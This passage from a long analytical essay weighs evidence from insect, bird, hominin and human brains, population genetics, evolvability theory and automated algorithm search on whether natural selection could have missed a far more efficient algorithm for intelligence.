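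Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, think that much of the difference between small and large brains comes from larger neurons and more copies of the same circuits. Large animals need some larger neurons for biophysical reasons. The extra circuits make the senses more precise, add detail to perception, and allow more parallel processing and memory storage. Chittka and Niven doubt that these additions produce the qualitative jumps in behaviour often attributed to large brains. They cite network models in which counting, attention and categorisation take very few neurons, and suggest that how a brain divides and connects its parts may matter more than its size.

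If Chittka and Niven are right that larger brains often repeat the same circuits, neuron counts are a poor guide to how much computation a particular kind of thinking needs. That supports the case for shortcuts, because a large brain might be doing something simple many times. But their argument is about what separates insects from vertebrates, and it doesn't show that human-level intelligence would survive without the repeated circuits. Reasoning about the world may depend on the detail and memory those circuits provide.

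Limited memory complicates the evidence from insects. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, which could store 5 billion bits at a generous five bits each. Byrnes's upper estimate for what a human brain has learned is 100 billion bits, twenty times as much. At that estimate, a bee could not hold an adult's knowledge even if it ran a perfect algorithm. A shortcut has to save computation, but it might still need a lot of memory. An engineer could add memory to a computer separately, whereas a brain uses the same synapses to store information and to compute. The absence of highly intelligent bees is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm that needs little computation but a lot of memory. If a mind needs only a twentieth of Byrnes's figure, a bee has enough memory and this objection no longer applies.

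### Smaller neurons and fewer neurons

A brain can be small because its neurons are small or because it has fewer of them. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* reports that newly active young of the orb-weaving spider *Leucauge mariana* have brains about 4 per cent the volume of an adult's. The average neuron's cell body is about 4 micrometres across in the young and 11 in the adult, so its volume differs by a factor of roughly 18. The brain layer that contains the cell bodies differs in volume by a similar factor, so the two brains have similar numbers of neurons. We therefore can't tell from the good performance of young spiders of a related species whether fewer neurons would have been enough.

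Birds are the most important case of small neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, and an unusually large share of them were in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex and its counterpart in birds. Their counts for two birds look like this beside counts for primates from Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues:

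| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium or cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

A raven's brain weighs about a quarter as much as a capuchin's but has slightly more neurons in the pallium, because its neurons are packed more tightly. If the two animals are about equally clever, the raven's algorithm is no better, judging by neuron count. At a raven's density, a human's 86 billion neurons would weigh about 560 grams, much less than they do now, but would do the same amount of computation.

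Bird neurons may also use less energy. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues reported that neurons in pigeons use about a third as much glucose as those in mammals. This is an advantage for an animal that has to fly, and it shows that mammals did not evolve the most energy-efficient neurons available. But it is an improvement in hardware, like a better computer chip, and not a shortcut, which would need fewer neurons, or less activity in them, for the same ability.

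AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) tried to test whether birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons differ in intelligence. It paired a macaw with a squirrel monkey, each with a little over 3 billion neurons, and a grey parrot with an owl monkey, each with about half as many. It gave 83 people descriptions of the animals' behavior in the wild, with clues to their identity removed where possible. The participants judged the two animals with more neurons more intelligent on balance, mostly because those animals used tools, but rated neither birds nor primates higher as a group.

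This evidence is weak because strangers' impressions of behaviour are a crude measure of intelligence, and tool use counted for so much that an animal could score lower just for lacking hands. AI Impacts also matched the animals by total neuron count. Mammals have a larger share of their neurons in the cerebellum, so the birds probably had more in the pallium. If the birds and monkeys were equally intelligent, the monkeys would then have slightly more ability per pallial neuron. But the result doesn't suggest a large advantage for either.

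### Planning in ravens

A few tests compare ravens with great apes, whose brains have many more neurons. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box by dropping a stone into it. Later they showed the birds the box without a stone, then took the box away. When the birds could then choose one object from a tray, they usually took the stone rather than a distractor, and used it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They also did well after a 17-hour delay, and when they had to save a token to exchange for food. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan about as flexibly as apes.

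A chimpanzee has six or seven billion neurons in its cortex, at least five times as many as a raven has in its pallium. If ravens really planned as well as chimpanzees, this would be one of the largest credible differences in neuron count known between animals that perform equally well on a demanding task. Across the whole brain, the chimpanzee has about thirteen times as many neurons, but that count includes its large cerebellum, and nobody knows how much the cerebellum contributes to planning.

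Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf doubted that the ravens had planned. The birds had repeatedly earned food with the stone, so they might have chosen it because they had come to value it, without thinking about the future. In 2018 Johan Lind showed that a computer simulation of associative learning, which only strengthened links between actions and rewards, could produce similar results. In a 2020 study by Markus Boeckle and colleagues, New Caledonian crows chose among several tools that had all earned them food, and some picked the one that would fit the apparatus they had just seen. A general liking for one tool cannot explain that choice, but the study tested very few birds.

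Small samples are a problem throughout research on the crow family. In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues tried to repeat earlier findings that Eurasian jays hide food according to what a watching rival can see or wants, and found little support for them. Their study tested a different ability in a different species, so it does not refute the raven experiment, but it makes a result from five birds less convincing. The fivefold saving that depends on that result is possible but not established.

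### How separate the bird and mammal brains are

Comparing ravens with monkeys would be more informative if their brains had evolved independently. Their last common ancestor lived over 300 million years ago. A mammal's neocortex has six layers, while most of a bird's pallium consists of clusters of cells. AI Impacts argues that if the two designs perform similarly, there must be more than one way to build an intelligent brain, and that working designs may be fairly easy for evolution to find once an animal has enough neurons.

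Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 compared how these brains develop. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked how sensory circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. They found that circuits with similar jobs in birds and mammals come from different regions of the embryo and form at different times, and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that birds and mammals have kept similar inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells, but that many of their excitatory neurons, which carry signals onwards, have diverged. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the genetic switches that control each cell type, and found that some excitatory cells in the bird pallium still resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

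So the two lineages evolved their larger circuits at least partly independently, from parts that both had inherited. If they arranged those circuits differently and still got about the same ability from each neuron, it is more plausible that both were near the best that such neurons can do.

But they also share synapses and perhaps the rules by which synapses change during learning. These shared features might set the limit, and if they do, neither search tested an algorithm that needed different ones. Two lineages are also too few to rule out a third design that would have done much better.

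### *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*

Two extinct relatives of modern humans had brains about as large as a chimpanzee's or slightly larger. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 426 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, from the Rising Star caves in South Africa, had a brain of roughly 460 to 610 cubic centimetres. If their brains were as dense with neurons as a modern human's, *H. floresiensis* had about 26 billion neurons and *H. naledi* had 28 to 37 billion. These estimates are rough because neurons can't be counted in a fossil.

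The team that described *H. floresiensis* in 2004 credited it with making stone tools, hunting young relatives of the elephant and using fire. Later work weakened the case for fire. In 2016 the excavators redated its bones to between 100,000 and 60,000 years ago, and the clearest evidence of fire in the cave where they were found is more recent and probably the work of modern humans. The tools resemble simple ones that earlier inhabitants of Flores made up to a million years ago. Some researchers argued that the best skeleton came from a modern human with a growth disorder, but this is unlikely, because a jaw and teeth about 700,000 years old, from similarly small people, have been found elsewhere on the island.

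In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues made bolder claims about *H. naledi*, reporting that it had buried its dead and engraved the cave walls between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues soon replied that there was no scientific evidence for either claim. They thought the team had neither shown that anyone dug the supposed graves nor ruled out natural explanations for how the bones got there. The engravings have no reliable date, so other visitors or natural weathering could have made them.

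If Berger is right that *H. naledi* mourned its dead and made symbols, that still would not show that it could learn science or mathematics. Even a fully human mind in a brain of 28 billion neurons would reduce the number of neurons by only about a factor of three.

If an extinct hominin had evolved a more efficient algorithm for intelligence, the chance that we would notice it from the remains is well below one. The earliest known members of our own species, from about 300,000 years ago, had brains close to ours in size but left little more than stone tools, hearths and animal bones. They may have had minds like ours without the accumulated culture to show it. A small-brained relative with the same abilities could have been just as hard to recognise.

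### Brain size and ability within a species

Comparing people with each other avoids most of the differences in bodies, senses and ways of life that complicate comparisons between species. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a single short reasoning test in over 13,000 people in Britain.

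Size matters more and software less than people often conclude from such a low figure. Most adults' brains are within about 20 per cent of the average size, so differences in size can have only a limited effect on scores. The rest of the variation in scores also includes education, health, luck on the day and small differences in wiring, none of which amounts to a different algorithm.

The correlation also doesn't prove that a larger brain causes higher scores, because good nutrition in childhood might increase both brain size and scores. Breeding experiments, such as those on guppies, test more directly whether size matters. If size causes part of the difference in people's scores, the effect is modest. Someone whose brain is larger than about 84 per cent of other people's would on average score 3 or 4 IQ points above the mean.

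Men's brains are about 10 per cent larger than women's on average, but average scores on broad intelligence tests differ little or not at all. So human brains can vary in size by that much without an obvious loss of intelligence. A shortcut, however, requires a tenfold reduction, and no healthy adult has ever had a brain a tenth of the usual size.

### How large a saving the cases allow

To think like a person, a bee would need an algorithm about 100,000 times more efficient than the human brain's. An algorithm a thousand times more efficient would be enough for an animal with slightly more neurons than a mouse, a hundred times for a magpie, and ten times for an animal with somewhat more neurons than a macaque. People have closely studied animals with brains of all these sizes, and a species that talked, taught its young mathematics or built machines would have been hard to miss. So it is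 almost certain that no well-studied living animal with a brain of these sizes has both such an algorithm and everything else that human-level intelligence needs.

Birds allow a tighter estimate: their advantage over us per neuron, if they have one, is probably less than tenfold. If each neuron in a macaw's pallium did the work of ten human ones, its 1.9 billion would be equivalent to 19 billion, more than the 16 billion in a human cortex. At the same ratio, a raven's would be equivalent to 12 billion, nearly twice the number in a chimpanzee's cortex, but even on the most favourable reading of the planning tests, ravens only about match chimpanzees. This estimate assumes that the birds' algorithm works as well at a small scale as at a large one, and that a macaw with a human's mental capacity would show it without hands, language or a culture to learn from, which it might not.

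The evidence supports much smaller savings in brain size than headlines about bees suggest. A bee has thousands of times fewer neurons than a monkey, but the tasks on which they seem equal need little computation, so that ratio is weak evidence about general intelligence. Ravens may plan as well as chimpanzees with about a fifth as many neurons, if the disputed results hold up. The fossils don't rule out something like human intelligence in a brain about a third the size of ours, but even that saving would be too small to count as a shortcut.

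## Which algorithms natural selection can reach

Natural selection has tested an enormous number of animals, but it works by keeping or discarding small changes to what their brains already do, not by trying algorithms at random. It can reach a shortcut only if a series of small changes leads there and each change lasts until the next one arises.

### How mutations spread

Most helpful mutations disappear, because a new mutation starts in one animal, which may die young or happen not to pass it on. In 1927 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population (fixation). If its carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring, the chance is about 2 per cent, and the mutation has to arise about 35 times before it is more likely than not to have spread.

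A successful mutation with advantage s also takes time to spread, roughly (2/s) × ln(2N) generations in a population of N animals with two copies of every gene. For a 1 per cent advantage and 10,000 animals, that is about 2,000 generations. This is short compared with 500 million years, so evolution has had time for a great many such changes.

Chance differences in who leaves offspring, which biologists call genetic drift, outweigh any advantage much smaller than 1/(2N) in a population of N animals, or 0.005 per cent for 10,000 animals. A shortcut would give an advantage well above that limit. If fitness rises in proportion to the energy an animal saves, a mutation that cut the human brain's energy use by 0.025 per cent would just reach the limit, because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. A 10 per cent cut would give an advantage 400 times as large. Drift can keep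 selection from preserving a tiny saving in one circuit, but it can't explain why no animal has a shortcut, unless the saving had to build up from tiny pieces.

### Steps that have to pay

Selection can't preserve a change for what it will make possible later. Suppose a better learning rule needs two mutations, A and B. Together they give a 1 per cent advantage, but A alone gives a 1 per cent disadvantage. In a population of 10,000, A alone has practically no chance of spreading to every animal. The pair is most likely to spread if B arises in one of the few animals that carry A before A dies out.

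How long that takes depends mostly on population size. Assume each mutation has a one in 100 million chance of arising each time an animal passes on the gene, which is close to the human rate for a given letter of DNA. In a population of 10,000, A then appears about once in 5,000 generations and leaves about 100 copies in all before it disappears. Each copy has a one in 100 million chance of acquiring B, and the pair then has a 2 per cent chance of spreading, so the whole process would take about 250 billion generations. In a population of a billion insects it would take only 2.5 million, because A would appear 100,000 times as often. But if the rule needed another harmful mutation first, even the insects would need 2.5 trillion generations.

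So natural selection might reach a shortcut two harmful steps away in insects but not in apes. This strengthens the small-brain argument against shortcuts that would fit in a bee's brain, but weakens it against a tenfold shortcut that works only in large brains, especially because large-brained animals breed slowly.

Neutral steps are easier because selection doesn't remove them, but they are still slow. At the same mutation rate, a particular neutral mutation spreads through a whole population about once in 100 million generations, whatever the population's size. Neutral change helps mainly when many different changes would work. An accidental duplicate of a gene can also change harmlessly while the original keeps working, much like the spare logic gates in the circuit experiment that Hanson describes.

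Darwin faced the same problem in explaining the eye. A patch of light-sensitive skin is useful, a cup-shaped patch is more useful, and a lens improves it again, so natural selection can favor each step. Nobody knows whether a similar series of useful steps leads from any existing brain to a much more efficient algorithm for thinking.

### What selection can learn from scores

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, tried to work out mathematically which behaviours can evolve in a reasonable time. He describes a situation as a list of n yes-or-no facts and supposes that each situation has an ideal response. An animal scores +1 when it gives that response and −1 when it doesn't. Its performance is its average score over the situations it meets:

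performance of r = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here r(x) is the animal's response to situation x, f(x) is the ideal response, and D(x) is how often x occurs. An animal that always responds ideally scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

In each generation of the model, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and each variant meets a limited number of situations. If any variants beat the current design by a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none do, a variant that does about as well can replace it. Valiant calls a class of behaviours evolvable if this process gets as close as we like to the ideal, from any starting point, with reasonable resources. The number of generations, variants and situations may grow as a power of n, such as n² or n³, but may not double with every added fact.

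Natural selection can easily reach some behaviours. Suppose an animal should respond only when facts 1, 2 and 3 are all true, and every combination of facts is equally common. An animal that always responds is wrong seven times out of eight. If a mutation makes it respond only when fact 4 is true, it is wrong half the time, which is an improvement even though fact 4 is irrelevant. Later mutations add the right conditions, and once these are all in place, dropping the irrelevant ones also reduces errors. With 100 facts, there are only about 10,000 ways to add, drop or swap one condition, so a population of ordinary size can try them all.

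Parity rules are the standard example of behaviour that cannot evolve this way. A parity rule picks out a secret subset of the facts and depends on whether an odd number of them are true. A learner that can look at individual examples can find the subset quickly. With three facts, if the answer is "odd" when only fact 1 is true, fact 1 must be in the subset. If the answer is "even" when only facts 1 and 2 are true, fact 2 must be in it too, and one more example settles fact 3. With 100 facts, each example gives one equation in 100 unknowns. A little over a hundred random examples are usually enough to identify the subset, and the standard method, Gaussian elimination, takes about a million simple steps.

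Scores alone give almost no information about the answer to the same puzzle. Any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all situations, so an animal whose rule is wrong about a single fact scores zero on average, the same as one whose rule is wrong about all of them. Partial progress therefore doesn't raise the average score, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible rules.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey by the computer scientist Lev Reyzin (2020), gives a formula for the minimum number of tests this requires. If each test measures a score to within a thousandth, which takes roughly a million experiences, a learner needs at least 6 × 10²³ tests. A population of a billion animals, each testing a different variant, would need about 600 trillion generations.

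In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the behaviours that can evolve in Valiant's model are exactly those a learner could acquire if it saw no examples and was given only how well each guess correlates with the right answers. Sexual reproduction doesn't remove this limit. Reyzin explains that mixing genes from two parents can reduce the number of generations when a search can run in parallel, but parity remains out of reach.

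*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) points out that evolvability in this sense is very restricted. Even rules that add up weighted facts and respond when the total is high enough can't evolve if evolution has to succeed whatever mix of situations the animals meet. Some of these rules can evolve if a near miss is penalized less than a bad error. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) confirmed some of the known results by simulation, but nobody had yet proved whether other simple classes, such as majority votes, can evolve.

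Valiant's theory predicts that organisms won't rely on parity, so it doesn't trouble him that parity looks unnatural. He thinks complicated mechanisms evolve in layers. Simple rules evolve for one purpose, and later rules can then use their outputs as facts. This can continue without limit as long as each layer is useful by itself.

### Selecting a learner

Valiant's theorem limits the behaviours that selection can fit directly to an unknown target, but selection could instead evolve an animal that learns the target during its lifetime. An animal that remembered a hundred examples and solved the equations could work out any parity rule. A shortcut to intelligence would be a learning algorithm, which is the same whatever the animal has to learn, and the theorem doesn't rule out any particular algorithm.

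*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* makes a similar point about theories that explain how people choose sensible actions by supposing that evolution supplied ready-made methods that make the choice easy. The paper argues that this only moves the hard work to evolution, which can't reliably do it with reasonable resources either. If the mind does the work instead, evolution only has to select general problem-solving abilities. The paper adds that evolving these abilities might still be impossible for other reasons.

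One such reason is that half a learning algorithm may be useless. An animal that did the first half of Gaussian elimination would have rearranged its equations without solving them. Simple association is easier to evolve, because an animal benefits from learning even one link between a smell and food, and each improvement in speed or memory adds to the benefit. Selection is therefore much more likely to find shortcuts that develop from rules like association than ones that work only when complete.

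The parity result also separates evolution from engineering less than it seems to. Reyzin lists gradient descent and most other machine learning methods as ones that can run on statistical summaries of the examples, so they fail on parity too. The few exceptions are variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing (the last two are ways of sorting examples into groups). When the mix of situations is fixed in advance, a learner that uses only correlations can learn everything that one with fuller statistics can, though it takes more steps. In principle, then, selection can reach whatever most current machine learning can. In practice the extra steps matter, because gradient descent calculates from one batch of examples how to adjust a million connections at once, while selection depends on trial changes and differences in how well the animals do.

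Gaussian elimination fails if even a modest share of the examples have wrong answers, and nobody has found a fast way to learn parity from such examples. Cryptographers trust the difficulty of this noisy problem enough to build codes on it. Animals constantly deal with noisy evidence, so parity is not a promising model for a shortcut to intelligence.

In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (2012), the engineer Alok Raj thinks that evolving a learner is the slow part. He argues that no algorithm learns everything efficiently from nothing, and that each learner needs built-in knowledge that only blind search can supply. He assumes that a human-level learner needs 400 million bits of this knowledge, that each improvement requires 30 bits to be right at once, and that a billion learners are alive at any time. Under these assumptions, evolution takes about 170 million years.

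The numbers are only illustrative, but the time depends far more on how many bits each improvement requires than on the total amount of knowledge. If each improvement required 40 bits instead of 30, the same calculation would give about 130 billion years, nearly ten times the age of the universe. Doubling the total amount of knowledge would only quadruple the time.

### Searches that take too long

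A path can be too long for evolution to complete even if every step increases fitness. Biologists often picture evolution as a population climbing a fitness landscape, in which neighbouring points are genotypes that differ in one gene and height is fitness. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Artem Kaznatcheev (2013) asks whether the population will reach any peak at all, whereas the usual worry is that it will get stuck on a low one.

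Kaznatcheev studied the NK model, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. When K is two or more, finding a fitness peak is as hard as any problem that people try to solve by repeated small improvements. He proved that on some of the model's fitness landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. If computer scientists are right that some problems of this type can't be solved quickly, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every such landscape.

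In 2019 he extended the work to landscapes with a single peak and no dead ends. On some of them, a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour still takes too long to reach the peak. As a rough estimate, if each step takes 2,000 generations of one year, 500 million years allow 250,000 steps in sequence, or more when several mutations spread at the same time. A landscape of 100 genes with two variants each has 10³⁰ points, so an uphill path could easily be longer than 250,000 steps.

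These results concern worst-case fitness landscapes and assume that the landscape doesn't change. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that populations can find peaks efficiently for some patterns of interaction between genes. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review of the field, calls the question underexplored. A population that never reaches the peak might also gain nearly all the available fitness in its first thousand steps. So the worst-case results undermine the idea that evolution must have finished optimising the brain's algorithm, but they don't show how much the algorithm could still improve.

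In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked how long evolution takes to discover a new function. Their model has a DNA sequence of length L and a target that includes every sequence close enough to an ideal one. All sequences outside the target are equally fit, so the population drifts. Reproduction is asexual, and mutations are rare enough to come one at a time.

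Drift rarely leads to the target. Suppose the sequence has 1,000 letters and half of them match the ideal. A random mutation is then three times as likely to spoil a matching letter as to correct a wrong one, because only one of the three possible changes to a wrong letter corrects it. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected search time grows exponentially with the sequence length, L, unless the target is so broad that it includes sequences that match the ideal no better than chance. This holds even if the search starts a few steps from the target. Searching with many populations in parallel from far away doesn't solve the problem, and recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor of about L.

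Their solution requires gene duplication to keep producing sequences that are a few mutations from the target. Most copies will drift away, but some will mutate straight to it. A copy with two wrong letters out of 1,000 has about a one in 4.5 million chance that its next two mutations are the right ones, and a large population can make that many attempts. This makes evolution good at finding new functions close to something it already has.

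For brains, the most important assumption is that the fitness landscape is flat. A learning rule slightly better than its predecessor probably increases fitness, so the landscape around existing rules is not flat. But a wide region where no change increases fitness may separate those rules from a very different algorithm.

Shortcuts could also be common. If many different arrangements of neurons produced human-level thought efficiently, evolution wouldn't need a path to any particular one. In an experiment that Chatterjee and colleagues mention, David Bartel and Jack Szostak found a new working RNA molecule in a large pool of random ones. Evolution would also find shortcuts more easily if mutations tended to produce simple patterns. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* reports that such a bias speeds up simulated searches for simple targets. The largest targets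 had only 256 bits, though, and real mutations may not share the bias.

### Algorithms that evolution found

Natural selection has produced some efficient algorithms. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha described one in the fruit fly's sense of smell. Signals about an odour arrive through about 50 channels and spread to about 2,000 cells in the fly's mushroom body. Each cell adds up roughly six channels, chosen more or less at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5 per cent, and the remaining hundred or so cells serve as a tag for the odour. Similar odours get similar tags, so a fly can apply what it learned about one smell to similar ones.

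Computer scientists have used the same idea, called locality-sensitive hashing, since the 1990s to search for similar items in large databases. Their usual methods compress the data, whereas the fly spreads 50 channels over 40 times as many cells and then uses only a few of them. Dasgupta and his colleagues tested the fly's version on standard collections of images and word data, and it found similar items more accurately than a conventional method with tags of the same length. Hashing is also on Reyzin's short list of techniques that don't reduce to statistical summaries. The fly uses hashing to recognise smells, not to solve parity puzzles, but this shows that selection can produce circuits that handle individual experiences in clever ways.

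Dopamine is a more general example. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton had published in 1988. The method adjusts predictions using an error:

error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

When a monkey unexpectedly got juice, the neurons fired. After it had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. The error in the equation follows the same pattern. An animal with this rule can learn which earlier events were good signs without waiting for the final reward.

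Sutton drew on animal experiments, so he did not find the rule independently of evolution. Neuroscientists also still disagree about what dopamine does. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported that dopamine signals in mice better fitted a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely cause. On either account, selection produced a general way of learning from experience, which makes it harder to argue that evolution could find only specialised tricks.

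Both examples make it more likely that evolution would find a good learning rule if the rule were short and useful in its early forms. They are weaker evidence about how thoroughly evolution searched, because researchers tend to recognise an algorithm in a brain when they already know a similar one from computer science, and nobody can count the good algorithms that no animal has.

### Automated search for learning rules

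Researchers have also run outer searches. One was AutoML-Zero, published in 2020 by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, which evolved machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the result. The search began with empty programs, changed instructions at random and kept the programs that were best at telling apart two kinds of object in small pictures.

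The evolutionary search found simple linear models first, then two-layer neural networks that learned by gradient descent, which took people decades to develop. When training examples were scarce, it also found a way of adding noise that resembles a standard remedy for that problem. So mutation and selection can find a general learning rule when partial versions of it already improve performance. But the tasks were tiny, and the available operations included arithmetic on whole tables of numbers, which suits neural networks very well. The search mostly found methods that people already had.

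*The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) acknowledged that evolutionary algorithms had done little to improve the best machine learning systems. Researchers mostly designed these systems by hand or tuned them with simpler searches. Hannun suspected that evolutionary algorithms were limited by their fixed parts, such as how a code translates into a network, because natural evolution can change those parts too.

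Junhyuk Oh and colleagues got further in *Nature* in 2025, with a search that did not rely on random mutation. Their learning rule was a neural network that took an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determined how to update the agent. The researchers calculated how small changes to this rule would have affected the agents' later scores, and adjusted it accordingly. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the best hand-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search.

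This is better evidence that evolution could have missed something, because the search used information that natural selection never has. When an animal dies, nothing calculates which change to its genes would have saved it. But the new rule is not a shortcut to intelligence, since it applies only to learning from rewards and its agents still practised each game for far longer than a person needs. The result shows that a better-informed search can improve on rules that experts had refined for years, but not that improvements of a factor of ten or more in computation were available.

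### What 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolution bought

Some people take Cotra's estimate of evolution's total computation as a sign of how thorough the search was. The estimate multiplies three rough figures. At any time, about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems are alive, most of them tiny worms. Each performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second, a guess based on a worm with about 300 neurons. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, to the nearest order of magnitude. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The estimate leaves out everything that happens outside nervous systems. It could also be a poor guide to how much computation a typical search needs if intelligent life arises on very few planets.

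Nearly all of that computation went into organisms' daily lives rather than evolution's search. A worm uses its neurons throughout its life to crawl towards food, but selection gets very little information from it, mainly how many offspring it left. The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a similar comparison for people in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Except for what culture preserves, this learning disappears at death, and the population's genes shift slightly. Pope concludes that evolution was shockingly inefficient in its use of computation.

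Hannun draws a different lesson from similar figures. Evolution ran for about a billion times as long as a person takes to become intelligent, and he thinks AI research should put more into evolutionary methods, even after allowing for evolution's inefficiency. The two lessons are partly compatible, since evolution may have done work that no single lifetime could do and still have wasted most of its computation.

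The number of births is a better measure of evolution's search than the number of operations. If a generation lasts about 12 days, or 10⁶ seconds, 10²¹ animals over 10¹⁶ seconds make 10³¹ births. Most of those animals were nearly identical to their parents. Even if every one had tried a completely new design, they could only have tried once each design that fits in about 100 bits, roughly the space a computer uses to store a 12-letter word. Evolution needed far fewer births than it had if each change on the way to a shortcut was an improvement. But if even 200 bits had to be right together before anything improved, a billion Earths would not have had enough births.

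## Whether a cheaper intelligence would have spread

If a shortcut, or an early version of one, did appear in some animal, it could have died out, but two pressures could have helped it spread. The first favours more intelligence, but only where a cleverer animal finds more food, avoids more danger or raises more young. The second favours the same intelligence for less energy, and it acts on any animal that already uses energy to maintain a large brain.

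### What a cheaper brain would save

An adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. Halving the brain's energy use would save 10 per cent of the body's resting energy, and cutting it to a tenth would save 18 per cent. Herculano-Houzel (2011) found in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that the brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons in the mammals she compared. A brain that needed a tenth as many neurons should therefore use about a tenth as much energy.

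An animal that needs 10 per cent less energy won't necessarily have 10 per cent more young, so suppose that only a tenth of the saving turns into extra offspring. Halving the human brain's energy use would then give an advantage of 1 per cent, which is 200 times the minimum that selection can reliably favour in a population of 10,000. Most mammals spend only 3 or 4 per cent of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8 per cent, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Even in a typical mammal, halving the brain's energy use would give an advantage of nearly 0.2 per cent on the same assumptions, about 35 times the minimum.

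In the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks, what’s the benefit of a brain?* (2026), the physicist Wolpert, who presumes that evolution made the brain thermodynamically efficient, calls the brain's energy use an "off-the-charts fitness cost". He says researchers had not rigorously examined the trade-off between that energy use and the benefits of intelligence. His co-organiser, the mathematical biologist Van Savage, points out that animals could do many intelligent things using little energy if they had unlimited time. An algorithm that used a tenth of the energy but took ten times as long to detect a leopard would probably not spread.

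Children would gain more than adults from a brain that used less energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined existing scans of brain size and glucose use. It found that the brain's glucose use peaks at around four or five years old, at a rate equal to 66 per cent of the body's resting metabolism, or 43 per cent of the energy a child needs in a day. Halving the brain's use at that age would free a third of the child's resting energy.

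The true saving could be smaller. Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022), in *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, note an argument that the brain's childhood peak may be up to 30 per cent lower when measured by oxygen use than by glucose use. That would reduce the brain's share of resting energy from 66 per cent to about 46, close to an older estimate of 44 per cent for five-year-olds. Halving the brain's energy use would still free more than a fifth of a child's resting energy.

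In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), Kuzawa said that young children's bodies can't grow faster because the brain needs so much fuel. Growth does slow at the ages when the brain uses most energy. But Aronoff and colleagues, who measured blood flow to the brain in 42 children, found that those with unusually high flow for their age did not have a lower body mass index than the others. Growth also takes only 1 or 2 per cent of a five-year-old's energy, since the child gains about 2 kilograms a year at a few kilocalories per gram. Children may grow slowly mostly because a small body needs less energy to maintain, or because they have so much to learn. If so, a brain that used less energy would help them survive hunger without making them grow up much sooner.

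### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments test directly how extra brain tissue helps and harms an animal. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred six lines of guppies, three for large brains and three for small ones. Nobody can weigh the brain of a living fish, so the researchers let each pair breed and then dissected the parents. According to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, the team started with 75 pairs in each of three replicates and bred the next generation from the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body length and the quarter with the smallest.

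After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by about 9 per cent in relative brain size. In one test, large-brained females were better than small-brained females at learning whether two or four symbols marked the place with food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts (by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females) and about 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

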